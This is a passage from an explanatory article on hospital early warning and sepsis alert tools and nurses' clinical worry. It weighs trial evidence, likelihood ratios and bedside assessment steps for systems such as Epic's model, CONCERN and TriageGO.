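| Epic Deterioration Index | 10.5% | 54% | 24% | 1 hour |
| Rothman Index | 8.0% | 47% | 27% | 0 hours |

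Even with the best scores, nearly three in four patients with a high-risk alert never deteriorated in this sense, though some may have avoided it because staff responded. The Rothman Index matches eCART's share of correct alerts by alerting for fewer patients, but it misses more than half of those who deteriorate. Its median warning time is zero because the researchers counted each missed patient as zero hours of warning.

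Nurses often recognize the cause of a false alarm. Edelson and colleagues mention long-standing, stable abnormalities such as atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and end-stage kidney disease. A score based only on the latest readings can flag such a patient day after day. The researchers think eCART avoids some of these alarms because it includes trends.

A score with more false alarms can still be the better choice for screening. The 2026 sepsis guidelines favor MEWS and another simple checklist for sepsis screening over a third tool that misses more patients, according to NEJM Clinician's *Updated Surviving Sepsis Guidelines*. Many false alarms are acceptable in screening if each one leads to a quick examination, but they do far more harm if each one leads to treatment.

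### What the nurse's assessment adds

Bayes' rule shows how to combine an alert with a nurse's assessment. It works with odds, which are the number of patients with sepsis divided by the number without it:

odds after the assessment = odds before the assessment × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a finding is how common the finding is among patients with sepsis divided by how common it is among patients without sepsis. A finding with a ratio below 1 lowers the probability of sepsis, and one with a ratio above 1 raises it.

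In the example with 1,000 patients, the odds of sepsis after an alert are 23 to 158, or about 0.146. If the nurse examines the patient and isn't worried, and that finding has a likelihood ratio of 0.3, the odds fall to 0.044, a probability of about 4 percent. If the nurse is worried instead, and that finding has a likelihood ratio of 3, the odds rise to 0.44, a probability of about 30 percent.

The ratios of 0.3 and 3 are invented. They would fit a nurse who worries about 18 of the 23 patients with true alerts and 41 of the 158 with false ones. That nurse would worry about 59 patients, 18 of whom have sepsis, and would not worry about the other 122, 5 of whom have it. A real nurse might do better or worse, and a quick look from the doorway might have a ratio close to 1, which would leave the probability of sepsis near 13 percent.

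With these ratios, a patient who has an alert but whose nurse is not worried is at slightly lower risk than the average patient without an alert. Of the 819 patients without alerts, 47 had sepsis, or nearly 6 percent. An alert from this weak model therefore gives staff less information than a good examination does. The alert's likelihood ratio is about 1.9, because 33 percent of patients with sepsis trigger it, compared with 17 percent of patients without sepsis.

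A stronger alert should be harder to dismiss. *Clinician perception of the effectiveness of an automated early warning system* gives a likelihood ratio of 13 for an alert that predicted severe sepsis or septic shock. If 7 percent of patients have the condition, such an alert raises the probability to about 50 percent. An unworried nurse's assessment with a likelihood ratio of 0.3 lowers it only to about 23 percent, and a patient with that risk of sepsis should still have further tests. A nurse deciding how much to trust an alert therefore needs to know what share of alerts on that ward are correct.

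The calculation also assumes that the ratio was measured in patients who already had an alert. If the tool alerts because of a fast pulse and the nurse is calm because the pulse on the monitor looks normal, both are based on the same number, so the nurse's calm adds little information. It adds more if it comes from something the tool doesn't use, such as the patient's easy conversation or warm, dry skin.

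### What clinicians thought after real alerts

For *Clinician Perception of a Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System* (2019), Ginestra, Giannini and colleagues surveyed clinicians after 362 sepsis alerts at the University of Pennsylvania's health system in 2016. Only 13 percent of the nurses thought the patient had sepsis, compared with 40 percent of the physicians and other prescribers. When they responded, 24 percent of the nurses and 13 percent of the prescribers found something new.

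The great majority of the nurses, then, didn't think the patient was septic when the alert came. They weren't necessarily right. The system was meant to identify patients at increased risk, so a nurse could correctly say that a patient had no sepsis at the time of the alert, and the patient could still develop it later. The gap between nurses and prescribers may also partly reflect differences in which patients each group answered about.

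The earlier conference abstract from this project, *Clinician perception of the effectiveness of an automated early warning system*, covers 247 alerts. Its percentages are different, but nurses were again less likely than prescribers to believe the patient had sepsis. Still, 40 percent of nurses found the alert helpful, compared with 13 percent of prescribers. Clinicians who liked the alerts mentioned better team communication and closer monitoring. Those who didn't complained that the alerts responded to irrelevant findings and to abnormalities the clinicians already knew about. An alert can apparently be useful to a nurse who disagrees with it, if it prompts a conversation or an extra set of vital signs.

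Views of newer systems are more favorable, but the evidence is thin. In *Quantifying Healthcare Provider Perceptions of a Novel Deep Learning Algorithm*, 77 percent of 114 clinicians who had received COMPOSER alerts rated their usefulness as positive or neutral. Only 34 of the 114 were nurses, and the 77 percent includes clinicians who were merely neutral. One clinician interviewed for *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* called Sepsis Watch very good at identifying septic patients. The hospital had created a new nursing role to run that program, so the clinician may have been judging the nurse's work as well as the alerts.

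Dismissing an alert doesn't always mean someone has assessed the patient. A nurse practitioner or physician assistant interviewed for *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition* had often clicked the button for no suspected sepsis just to clear the screen while doing something else. That click provides no evidence about the patient, so it would be a mistake to give it a likelihood ratio of 0.3.

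### What to do at the bedside

An alert justifies another look at the patient at once. It does not by itself justify a treatment that could harm this patient.

The current sepsis guidelines are consistent with this approach. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026) describes sepsis as definite, probable, possible or unlikely based on the patient's history, an examination and diagnostic tests, and does not list a tool's score among these. It suggests that hospitals use a "sepsis huddle," in which staff from several professions meet at the bedside after a positive screen to discuss and speed up diagnosis and treatment. This recommendation is conditional because the evidence is of low certainty.

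Before anyone calls a huddle, the nurse can check most of what matters in about ten minutes:

- Repeat the vital signs with the patient at rest, and count breaths for a full minute.
- Talk to the patient and listen for confusion, drowsiness or unusually short answers. Ask a relative whether the patient seems normal.
- Look and feel for cold, clammy or mottled skin, and check how much urine the patient has passed.
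- Look for a source of infection, such as a new cough, a painful abdomen, a red wound or an inflamed site around a catheter or drip.
- Open the alert and check the readings behind it. They may be old, wrong or easy to explain.
- Compare the new readings with those from earlier in the stay, and look for recent laboratory results.

Suppose a sepsis alert appears at 10:20 for a 68-year-old man who had a hip replacement two days ago. The screen shows a pulse of 118 and a breathing rate of 24, which an assistant measured at 10:05, just after the man had walked down the corridor with a physiotherapist. He is now sitting in a chair with a newspaper, and his nurse isn't worried. After he has rested, his pulse is 86 and his breathing rate is 16. His temperature is normal, his wound is dry and he talks in full sentences. The walk explains the alert, so the nurse records this and plans another set of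 readings for 11:30.

If his pulse is still 112 and he still takes 24 breaths a minute after the rest, the walk no longer explains the alert, and the nurse should call a prescriber even if he says he feels fine. The cause might be bleeding or a blood clot in the lung rather than an infection, but he needs an examination in any case.

The next steps differ greatly in how much they can harm a patient who turns out not to have sepsis. *Hour-1 Sepsis Bundle* lists five steps that clinicians should start promptly once they recognize sepsis: a lactate test, blood cultures, antibiotics, intravenous fluids and, if needed, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure).

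| Action | Who usually decides | Possible harm if the patient has no sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Examine the patient and repeat vital signs | Nurse | A few minutes of the nurse's time |
| Take vital signs more often for several hours | Nurse | More work and disturbed sleep |
| Lactate test and blood cultures | Prescriber, or nurse under a standing order | A needle stick, or a contaminated sample that leads to needless antibiotics |
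| Antibiotics | Prescriber | Allergic reaction, kidney damage, bowel infection, resistant bacteria |
| Large volume of intravenous fluid | Prescriber | Fluid in the lungs if the heart or kidneys can't cope |
| Vasopressors | Prescriber | Irregular heartbeat, or poor blood flow to the fingers, toes or bowel |

The nurse can take the first two steps without asking anyone and stop them at any time. Blood tests carry little risk and can settle the question, so a nurse who is unsure should ask for them early. Some hospitals let nurses start the tests. *Impact of manual sepsis screening in hospitalized adult patients* reviewed studies in which nurses did nearly all the screening, and in two of the programs, nurses could begin the sepsis workup. In every study, a positive screen led to a call to a physician or another senior colleague.

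Fluids need more care because staff can't easily remove them. *Evidence-based fluid resuscitation of the septic HFpEF patient* describes guidance that called for giving every patient with severe sepsis or septic shock 30 milliliters per kilogram of body weight within three hours, which is 2.1 liters for someone who weighs 70 kilograms. The review reports criticism that the rule made no exception for patients whose bodies already hold too much fluid, such as those with heart failure. Adam Hart's dialysis patient in Nevada had a similar problem. A nurse who suspects that a protocol's standard treatment is unsafe for a patient should tell the prescriber exactly why and ask what to give instead.

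There is usually time to investigate before treating. According to *Evolution of Sepsis Management in the Emergency Department*, the 2026 guidelines recommend antibiotics immediately, ideally within one hour, for patients with septic shock or with probable or definite sepsis. For possible sepsis without shock, they allow a short, focused investigation, with antibiotics within three hours if clinicians are still concerned about infection. The three hours are meant for this investigation, so the nurse should begin it promptly. According to the review *Sepsis*, staff should draw blood cultures before the first dose if this doesn't delay treatment.

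### When a calm-looking patient still needs a prescriber

Some seriously ill patients look well. The exceptions below come from general clinical knowledge of how age, illness and drugs can hide an infection, because the sepsis alert evaluations above did not test them.

Transplant recipients and patients on chemotherapy or high-dose steroids may not develop a fever or the usual signs of inflammation. Older people with sepsis may have a normal temperature, and their only signs may be slight confusion, a fall or not eating. Beta blockers, which many people take for heart disease or high blood pressure, can keep the pulse slow when it would otherwise race. Young, fit adults may have a normal blood pressure until shortly before they collapse. For any of these patients, a nurse who isn't worried should still tell a prescriber about the alert and ask whether to draw blood.

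A prescriber should also see any patient whose new readings are clearly abnormal or have worsened over several sets, even if the patient looks comfortable. The same applies to a patient with a raised lactate level, even if their blood pressure is normal. The nurse's impression is less reliable when the nurse has just met the patient, or when the patient can't describe symptoms because of dementia, a language barrier or sedation. If the nurse can't explain the alert, or the score keeps rising after the examination, getting a second opinion is safer than dismissing the alert again.

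A patient with low blood pressure, new confusion, mottled skin or serious difficulty breathing needs the rapid response team urgently, and the nurse should call without waiting to find out whether the alert was right.

Hospitals can set a time limit for the joint examination. *Clinicians Are Skeptical of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis* describes an older warning system that alerted the nurse, the prescriber and the rapid response coordinator, who then had 30 minutes to meet at the bedside. But each patient could trigger the alert only once during a stay, so a patient who triggered it while well on Monday would get no second warning if they became septic on Thursday.

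UC San Diego's eight-hour silencing of COMPOSER alerts creates a similar gap. In the evaluation of Epic's second model, half of the true alerts at Emory came less than two hours before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. A patient could therefore become septic well within an eight-hour silence. A nurse who dismisses an alert should set a time for the next examination and pass the alert on at handoff.

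### Whether dismissing alerts will cost lives

The obvious objection is that some patients whose alerts nurses dismiss have sepsis and will die of it. With the invented ratios above, 5 of the 122 patients who don't worry the nurse have sepsis. In the 2026 evaluation of Epic's second model, about one in ten patients with sepsis died in the hospital. If nurses dismissed alerts without examining the patients, and treatment then came too late, some would probably die unnecessarily.

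There is also good evidence that sepsis alerts can help. The largest trial that Prescott and colleagues cite is SCREEN, which covered 60,055 patients. Deaths in the hospital within 90 days were 15 percent less frequent (plausible range 7 to 23 percent) after wards introduced an electronic alert, staff education and feedback. In a smaller randomized trial in an emergency department, a sepsis flag and a notification to the pharmacist shortened the time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Patients in that group also spent slightly more days alive and out of the hospital.

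SCREEN compared visible alerts with hidden ones. According to its *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial*, 45 wards in five hospitals switched from hidden to visible alerts at different times. The result supports having alerts and responding to them. It doesn't show that staff should start antibiotics or fluids whenever an alert appears, because the trial didn't compare treating every patient who had an alert with letting clinicians examine the patient and decide. The result also combines patients with and without sepsis, so part of the benefit may have come from closer attention to sick patients in general.

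The 2021 study gives a rough idea of how often an alert could have made a difference. Epic's first model alerted in 6,971 hospital stays. In 183 of them, or one in 38, the patient had sepsis and clinicians had not given timely antibiotics. If each alert led to a ten-minute examination, nurses would spend a little over six hours for each such patient. Most hospitals should consider that worthwhile for a condition this deadly. If each false alert took close to an hour, as Elven Mitchell says it can at Kaiser's hospital in Modesto, nurses would spend more than 35 hours, which would delay care for other patients on the ward, and alert fatigue would add to the harm.

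Treating every patient who triggers an alert would have much greater drawbacks. In the example with 1,000 patients, a hospital that gave antibiotics after every alert would treat 23 patients with sepsis and 158 without it, and would miss another 47 who have sepsis. Some of the 158 would need antibiotics anyway for a milder infection, but others would risk side effects without benefiting. Large volumes of fluid would put patients with heart or kidney failure at immediate risk.

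The objection therefore applies most strongly to dismissing an alert from the screen alone, as the clinician in Pennsylvania did, and much less to dismissing it after a proper examination. Staffing also matters, because a nurse with eight patients and four alerts in an hour may not have time to examine every patient flagged and will have to choose whom to see by impression. When that happens, the alerts can't work as intended, and the nurse should ask the charge nurse or the rapid response team to see some of the patients.

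## When the nurse is worried and the tool is not

A tool can be right about nearly every patient it doesn't flag and still miss almost half of those who die. *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration* (2013) covered about 20,000 hospital patients. Of those who never triggered an alert, 98.8 percent survived, but that group still accounted for 206 of the 450 deaths. A nurse's worry may be the only warning for some of the patients a tool misses.

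### How a low score can do harm

A low score only estimates the risk for patients with similar data, but staff may read it as a finding about the individual patient. Sebat, Sebat and colleagues (2026) note in *Changes in vital signs of hospitalized patients may not identify the need* that in more than 8 million published observations, 0.06 percent of patients with a NEWS below 5 died within 24 hours, compared with 1.78 percent of those who scored 5 or higher. Few of the low-scoring patients would have worried a nurse, so the 0.06 percent figure is weak evidence of the risk for those who did.

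Death within a day is also a narrow measure of danger. In Sebat and colleagues' data, staff called the rapid response team for 308 patients whose NEWS, calculated afterward, was below 5. Only one died within 24 hours, but others may have needed urgent treatment. *Predicting patient deterioration by nurse intuition* gives the example of a patient with a heart attack who needs emergency care but has a NEWS below 5.

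A low score can delay a call if the nurse waits for the next readings to raise the score above the threshold. On three surgical wards in a Dutch teaching hospital, nurses expressed worry 605 times in a year about patients with normal vital signs. They called the attending physician only 62 of those times, and more than half of the calls led to necessary treatment. Some of the other 543 worries were probably mild, but some of those patients may have needed a physician.

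When the nurse does call, a low score can weaken the case for the physician to come. The physician may be on another ward, looking at a reassuring score while the nurse says over the phone that the patient "isn't right." Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015), in *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, note that nurses without objective evidence can find it harder to get help if the hospital's calling criteria don't include worry. Danish nurses in *Nurses' Experiences and Perceptions of two Early Warning Score systems* found scores useful but were frustrated by their inflexibility and feared making mistakes when modifying them.

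### What nurses notice

Douw and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of what makes nurses worry. They condensed 170 descriptions into 37 signs, which they grouped under ten indicators. Scores such as NEWS2 do not include most of these signs.

| Indicator | What a nurse might notice | What NEWS2 uses |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing | Can't finish a sentence, noisy breathing | Breathing rate, oxygen saturation, extra oxygen |
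| Circulation | Paler than usual, clammy, cold feet | Pulse, systolic blood pressure |
| Temperature | Shivering | Temperature |
| Mental state | Vague, slower, less talkative | Reduced alertness or new confusion |
| Agitation | Restless, presses the call button more often | Nothing |
| Pain | New or increasing pain | Nothing |
| Unexpected course | Not eating, swollen abdomen, slow recovery | Nothing |
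| The patient's own account | Feels unwell or has a sense of doom | Nothing |
| The nurse's impression | The patient's face or behavior looks different | Nothing |
| Knowing without a reason | A gut feeling | Nothing |

Gut feeling and the nurse's general impression were the most common indicators, each appearing in 11 of the 18 studies. Neither appeared in the five studies that analyzed rapid response calls made out of worry. Nurses may wait for something concrete before they call, or may write a symptom on the form because "gut feeling" looks unprofessional.

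The Dutch-Early-Nurse-Worry-Indicator-Score (DENWIS) is a checklist of the first nine indicators. Nurses on surgical wards filled it in once a shift and whenever they felt worried. Adding the indicators to a score based on vital signs improved the prediction of unplanned intensive care and unexpected death. But the research excluded patients who did not speak the local language and those with impaired mental capacity, who are among the hardest to assess. *Early Warning Scores to Support Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring* recommends using such a checklist alongside wearable sensors so that staff don't rely too heavily on the technology.

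Sebat and colleagues tested a similar idea on 4,581 patients at a California hospital between 2013 and 2018. When the rapid response team arrived, its nurse recorded signs such as cold skin, labored breathing and an altered mental state. A model using eight of these observations predicted death within 24 hours with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for NEWS. Four of the observations alone also predicted death better than NEWS. Of the 520 patients with none of the four, 2 died within 24 hours, compared with 116 of the 857 with at least two.

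This study shows that bedside signs carry information about very ill patients, but it doesn't test worry when the score is low, because staff had already called for help and 93 percent of the patients had a NEWS of 5 or more. The researchers also tested their model on the same patients they used to build it, which tends to make a model look better than it is.

### How accurate worry is

Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019), in *The fifth vital sign*, asked nurses on two medical and two surgical units at the Mayo Clinic in Rochester, Minnesota, to score their worry about each patient from 0 to 4. The nurses gave a score at the start of a shift and again whenever their worry changed. A score of 0 or 1 meant that the nurse did not think the patient was actively deteriorating, and scores from 2 to 4 meant increasing worry. The study covered 31,159 patient-shifts (one patient during one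 shift).

Three reviewers who did not know the nurse's score examined each of 492 events in which a nurse had given a 3 or 4, or had given a 2 and asked a prescriber to come. In 380 cases, or 77 percent, at least two reviewers agreed that the patient was deteriorating significantly and would have benefited from a physician's examination. The other 23 percent or so were false calls. Roughly 80 percent of sepsis alerts are false, but comparing the two rates favors the nurses because a patient can benefit from an examination without having sepsis or needing intensive care.

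Worry also predicted transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, with an AUROC of 0.92 or 0.96 depending on how the researchers grouped the scores. The likelihood ratio was 17.8 for a score of 3 or 4 and 40.4 for a score of 4. The article's discussion wrongly gives 40.4 as the ratio for a score of 3 or more. Part of this accuracy comes from the nurses' own calls, which can lead to a transfer.

The likelihood ratio shows why a low score doesn't cancel a nurse's worry. Suppose 5 in every 1,000 patients with a low score will need intensive care within a day. If the nurse gives a 3 or 4, a likelihood ratio of 17.8 raises the risk from 0.5 percent to about 8 percent. The true ratio is probably smaller for these patients, because part of a nurse's worry usually comes from abnormal vital signs. With a ratio of 6, the risk would still rise to about 3 percent. The calculation already accounts for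 the low score, so a physician who discounts the worry because the score is low counts the score twice.

Romero-Brufau and colleagues put the risk of transfer at 5.8 percent per patient-day after a score of 4, up from 0.15 percent for all patients. These figures may be too low. The study recorded 76 transfers, or about 0.7 percent per patient-day if shifts lasted eight hours. With that baseline, a likelihood ratio of 40.4 would put the risk after a score of 4 at about 23 percent.

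The study also recorded what happened when worry increased during a shift.

| Worry score reached | Times recorded | Nurse called a prescriber | Prescriber came to the bedside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,025 | 93% | 29% |
| 3 | 313 | 97% | 38% |
| 4 | 92 | 98% | 43% |

Nurses nearly always called prescribers, but even at the highest level of worry, the prescribers came less than half the time. Some may have given orders by phone or left the examination to the rapid response team, which received a call within 24 hours of a score of 4 in 63 percent of cases. The prescribers had not been told about the scoring system, so they may not have understood a nurse who mentioned "a 4".

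New nurses' worry is less reliable. Reviewers confirmed 68 percent of the events from nurses with less than a year's experience and 79 percent of those from more experienced nurses. Two nurses who assessed the same patient agreed 93 percent of the time on whether the patient was deteriorating, but they would have agreed about 90 percent of the time if each had chosen 5 percent of patients at random.

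The Mayo study also does not show how many deteriorating patients nurses failed to worry about. Reviewers looked only at events that nurses had identified, so they could not find a patient who deteriorated unnoticed and recovered on the ward. In Toronto, nurses were much less successful at predicting which patients would die or need intensive care at some point in their stay. Worry may be a better indicator of a change happening now than of what will happen over the next two weeks.

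*When Nurses Worry* (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025), a review of 22 articles, found that hospitals often use worry as a reason to call for help, although its meaning isn't always clear. One nurse may use the word "worry" for mild unease and another for near certainty. A graded scale like Mayo's can reduce that confusion if the person receiving the call knows the scale.

### Calling the rapid response team on worry alone

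Some hospitals let nurses call the rapid response team because they are worried, even if every vital sign is normal. Others count worry only when readings are also abnormal, which makes an early call harder. In Douw and colleagues' review, six of the seven Australian teams accepted worry as a criterion, while the three British teams used combined vital sign scores without it. Britain has since introduced Martha's Rule, which lets anyone alarmed about a patient, including relatives, request an urgent review. The rule followed the death from sepsis of a 13-year-old girl whose family's concerns had not led to action.

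The best figures on such calls come from the Hospital Israelita Albert Einstein in São Paulo. *Nurse worry as a trigger for rapid response team activation improving outcomes* (Gentil, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 4,634 rapid response calls from 2021 and 2022. Nurse worry was the only reason for 1,263 of them (27 percent). Forty percent of those patients went to intensive care, compared with 50 percent of patients whose vital signs alone had prompted the call.

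Gentil and colleagues suggest that calling out of worry may prevent some transfers because help arrives earlier. The patients may also have been less ill to begin with, and an observational study can't separate these explanations. But if two in five worry calls end in intensive care, nurses are not calling frivolously. Six hours before the call, only 4.4 percent of patients in the worry group had a MEWS above 5. The share was just as low in the other groups, so the score gave little early warning whatever the reason for the call.

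It is still uncertain whether accepting nurses' worry as a criterion saves lives. Douw and colleagues found no clear answer in 2015, and the São Paulo study was not designed to test this.

### CONCERN, a model based on how nurses chart

A rapid response call depends on a nurse deciding to make it. The CONCERN Early Warning System instead estimates nurses' concern from their charting and shows the result to everyone caring for the patient. The idea came partly from a communication problem. According to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*, nurses document their concerns throughout the record, for example in comments beside vital signs, but other staff rarely view them.

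Rossetti (2025), in *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, describes how the model works:

1. A nurse who is concerned about a patient behaves differently. The nurse might check vital signs every two hours when the ward's policy requires a check every six, or withhold a scheduled dose of metoprolol because the patient's pulse is near 60 instead of the usual 90.
2. The record stores these actions with their times. Every hour, the software processes the past 24 hours of data, including how often nurses made entries and whether they made them at unusual times.
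3. The software applies the combination of models that best fits the patient's situation, such as a patient who has been in intensive care for five hours on a Friday night.
4. It estimates the risk of an unplanned transfer to intensive care, sepsis, cardiac arrest or death within the next 24 hours, and turns it into a green, yellow or red score.
5. The color appears in the patient list that nurses and prescribers see when they log in. They can open it to see the factors behind the score, its trend over up to 72 hours and how the patient compares with others in the hospital.

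CONCERN deliberately uses clinicians' suspicions, which Epic's first sepsis model may have picked up unintentionally. This can help because the person who sees the score may not be the person who was worried. If the worried nurse sees a yellow score, though, it may only reflect the nurse's own extra checks.

A green score does not prove that a patient is safe either. A nurse who became worried ten minutes ago will have added little to the past day's charting, and a nurse with too many patients may be worried but have no time for extra checks. In a 2026 presentation, Rossetti reported that the model identified 64 percent of deteriorating patients on acute care wards and 59 percent in intensive care. A separate analysis included 100 trial patients who had an unplanned transfer to intensive care before confirmed sepsis. The score had risen in the preceding 48 hours for only 54 of them, though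 some of the others may already have had a raised score.

Clinicians who reviewed 37 cases agreed with the score in 36. They disagreed about one patient, whose score had stayed green throughout. They had reviewed only five of the 128 patients whose scores stayed green, so the overall agreement of 97 percent is weak evidence about how often a green score is wrong.

### The CONCERN trial

The trial ran between October 2020 and October 2022 in 74 units of four American hospitals. The researchers randomly assigned 37 units to show the score and 37 to continue with usual care. Randomizing whole units made sense because a nurse could hardly use the score for some patients and ignore it for others. The analysis covered 33,024 patients in the CONCERN group and 27,869 in the usual care group. It excluded patients receiving palliative care and those with orders not to resuscitate or intubate.

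According to NEJM Journal Watch, 0.55 percent of patients in the CONCERN group died in the hospital, compared with 0.95 percent under usual care, so about one fewer patient died for every 250 treated. The reduction in the risk of death, as estimated with the trial's statistical model, was 35.6 percent. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports that hospital stays were more than half a day shorter and the risk of sepsis 7.5 percent lower. Patients in the CONCERN group were also roughly 25 percent more likely to move to intensive care.

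More transfers to intensive care can be a good result. If the score leads staff to transfer patients before they collapse, transfers should rise and deaths should fall. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, a review of trials of other monitoring systems, did not rank them by transfers because a transfer can mean either that the patient got worse or that staff responded properly.

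The trial can't show that the extra transfers saved the lives, though Rossetti's presentation offers some support for the idea. Among the 54 patients whose score had risen, each hour between the rise and the transfer was associated with 28 percent higher odds of death, and all the patients who died had waited at least 36 hours. But this is a very small group, and the 28 percent figure can't hold over long delays, because compounded over ten hours it would multiply the odds of death by almost 12.

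The trial also cannot separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the rest of the rollout. Hospitals held meetings with staff, trained them and handed out pocket cards and posters. Nurses may have watched patients more closely because they knew the score depended on their charting. Physicians may have responded to any colored marker that drew attention to a sick patient. The trial compared CONCERN only with usual care. Comparing it with a button for "I am worried about this patient" would test whether the model adds anything to asking the nurse.

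The result contrasts with the 2013 trial, in which notifying a nurse about a patient's risk changed neither deaths nor transfers. A plausible reason is that the nurse often already knew about the risk, while CONCERN also informed the prescriber. The models and hospitals also differed, so this explanation is a guess.

The researchers had planned to compare each unit with its own results from before the trial, but they analyzed individual patients instead because so many moved between units. This change was reasonable, but it removed a check on whether the two groups of units had differed from the start. The trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, lists deaths, length of stay, cardiac arrests, transfers and readmissions in its stated aim, but not sepsis, so the small reduction in sepsis deserves less weight than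 the reduction in deaths. Rossetti is a co-inventor of the technology, so the results would be much more convincing if an independent group replicated them.

### What happens when charting changes

CONCERN works only if charting reflects nurses' choices. Suppose a ward requires vital signs every six hours, and a worried nurse takes them every two. The difference between four sets a day and 12 is easy to detect. If the hospital then gives every patient a sensor that records vital signs every 15 minutes, each patient has 96 sets a day whether or not anyone is worried. The readings may be better, but their frequency can no longer be used to tell whether a nurse is worried.

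Software that writes notes from recorded speech could cause similar problems. It might add comments that a nurse would not have bothered to type, or enter comments at different times than a nurse would. Rossetti warns that such tools will probably change both nurses' documentation and the data that models receive. A hospital that introduces this software would have to test CONCERN again and probably retrain it.

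The researchers anticipated that nurses might chart differently once they knew about the score, so their protocol allowed for a new version of the model every three months. An interim check at the first site found no need for an update, and they used the same version throughout. That is reassuring about the trial but doesn't cover automated charting or several years of use.

Nurses could also change their charting on purpose, and some say they already do to avoid negative flags. If managers treated a red score as a sign of poor care, nurses might check a worrying patient less often or chart the checks later, which would lower the score when it should rise. A nurse who can't get a physician to come might instead chart extra readings to turn the score red.

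Nurses can sometimes chart less without causing harm. According to Rossetti, when hospitals relaxed documentation rules during the COVID-19 pandemic, busy nurses kept recording essential clinical data such as vital signs but cut back on routine entries required by regulation. Removing such entries could make the remaining signs of concern easier to detect.

Missing entries also need careful interpretation. In a hypothetical case Rossetti describes, a patient's meal is late, so the nurse withholds insulin to keep the patient's blood sugar from falling too low. A tool that treats the missing dose as an error could prompt a physician to give it, with dangerous results.

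### What to do when the score stays low

*Surgical nurses’ responses to worry* reports that neither the research literature nor the guidelines explain how nurses should act on worry. The steps below draw on the studies above and on ordinary clinical practice. As with a sepsis alert, a patient in obvious danger needs the rapid response team before any of these steps.

1. Say what has changed and since when. "She chatted through breakfast and now answers in single words" gives a physician more to act on than "she doesn't look right." A nurse who can't name the change should say so and call anyway.
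2. Repeat the key measurements and chart them at once. Check blood sugar if the patient is drowsy, confused or clammy. Press a fingertip for five seconds and time how long its color takes to return, since more than three seconds suggests poor circulation.
3. Call the prescriber, or the rapid response team if the hospital accepts worry as a reason, without waiting for the score to rise. Mention the low score and explain which of the signs it leaves out.
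4. Agree on a time by which someone will examine the patient, and on what would justify an earlier call to the rapid response team.

The woman with pneumonia and COPD had a NEWS2 of 3 on the scale for her lung disease. Suppose that by 2:45 her breathing rate has risen from 22 to 24 breaths a minute and her fingertip takes four seconds to regain its color after being pressed, but her other readings haven't changed. Her NEWS2 is still 3, because both breathing rates score 2 points and the fingertip test isn't scored. The nurse calls the prescriber, who agrees to come by 3:15, and the nurse plans to take another set of readings at 3:00. If the woman becomes confused, or nobody has come by 3:15, the nurse calls the rapid response team. If the prescriber comes and finds nothing, they should still set a time for the next examination, and the nurse should mention the worry at handoff.

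Extra calls take time from other patients, but the burden seems modest, judging by the Mayo figures. Reviewers did not confirm 112 events in 31,159 patient-shifts, or about one false call every four days on a 25-bed ward. In São Paulo, a department that admitted about 72,000 patients in two years made fewer than two calls a day to the rapid response team based on worry alone.

Encouraging nurses to call more often would add calls about milder worries, and more of those would be false alarms. If the Dutch nurses had also called about the 543 worries they kept to themselves, each ward would have had one more call every two days. Suppose only one in ten of those patients needed treatment and each unnecessary call took a physician 20 minutes. Physicians would then spend about three hours on unnecessary calls for each patient they helped. That seems worthwhile if the treatment prevents serious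 harm, but less so at night, when one physician may be covering several wards.

Intensive care beds may be a tighter limit than physicians' time. Peter Liu, who reviewed the CONCERN trial for JournalFeed, was enthusiastic about the system but advised hospitals to expand intensive care capacity before adopting one like it. If the unit is full, an earlier call can still bring a physician, closer monitoring and treatment on the ward, but some of the trial's benefit may depend on a free bed.

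## How a tool's output changes what nurses decide

In the New York and Toronto comparisons, nurses gave their answers without seeing a score. In ordinary use, a nurse has often seen the tool's output before deciding, and it can influence the decision. Their agreement with the tool is then weaker evidence about the patient.

The earlier sepsis example shows how much weaker a nurse's worry becomes as evidence of sepsis when the alert influences it. Among 181 patients with alerts, a nurse who judged independently worried about 59, and 18 of those, about 30 percent, had sepsis. If the alert itself made the nurse worry about half of the other patients too, the nurse would worry about roughly 120 in total, and only about 20 of them, or 17 percent, would have sepsis. The alert alone implied 13 percent, so the nurse's worry would add very little information.

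Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, traces the idea to research on aviation. Frequent false alerts can have the opposite effect, alert fatigue, in which nurses begin to dismiss alerts. Nurses who rely on a tool for years might also lose some of their ability to judge without it, though this is still a hypothesis.

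### How a triage tool arrives at a level

Emergency triage is a good setting for studying automation bias because the nurse and the tool answer the same question within minutes of each other. Hospitals want help with triage because errors are common. The study protocol *Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)* cites error rates between 14.5 and 33 percent and notes that triage research has often overlooked clinicians' biases.

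*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes TriageGO, a tool that came out of Johns Hopkins University. It works in five steps:

1. The software takes the patient's age, sex, way of arriving, vital signs, main complaint and active medical problems, which staff collect at triage anyway.
2. Models built for that particular hospital estimate three probabilities. One is for critical care, meaning intensive care or death in the hospital. The others are for emergency surgery and for admission.
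3. If the probability of critical care or surgery passes a threshold, the tool recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise, the probability of admission determines whether it recommends 3, 4 or 5.
4. The recommended level appears on the nurse's screen within seconds, with a written reason.
5. The nurse assigns a level, which may differ from the recommendation.

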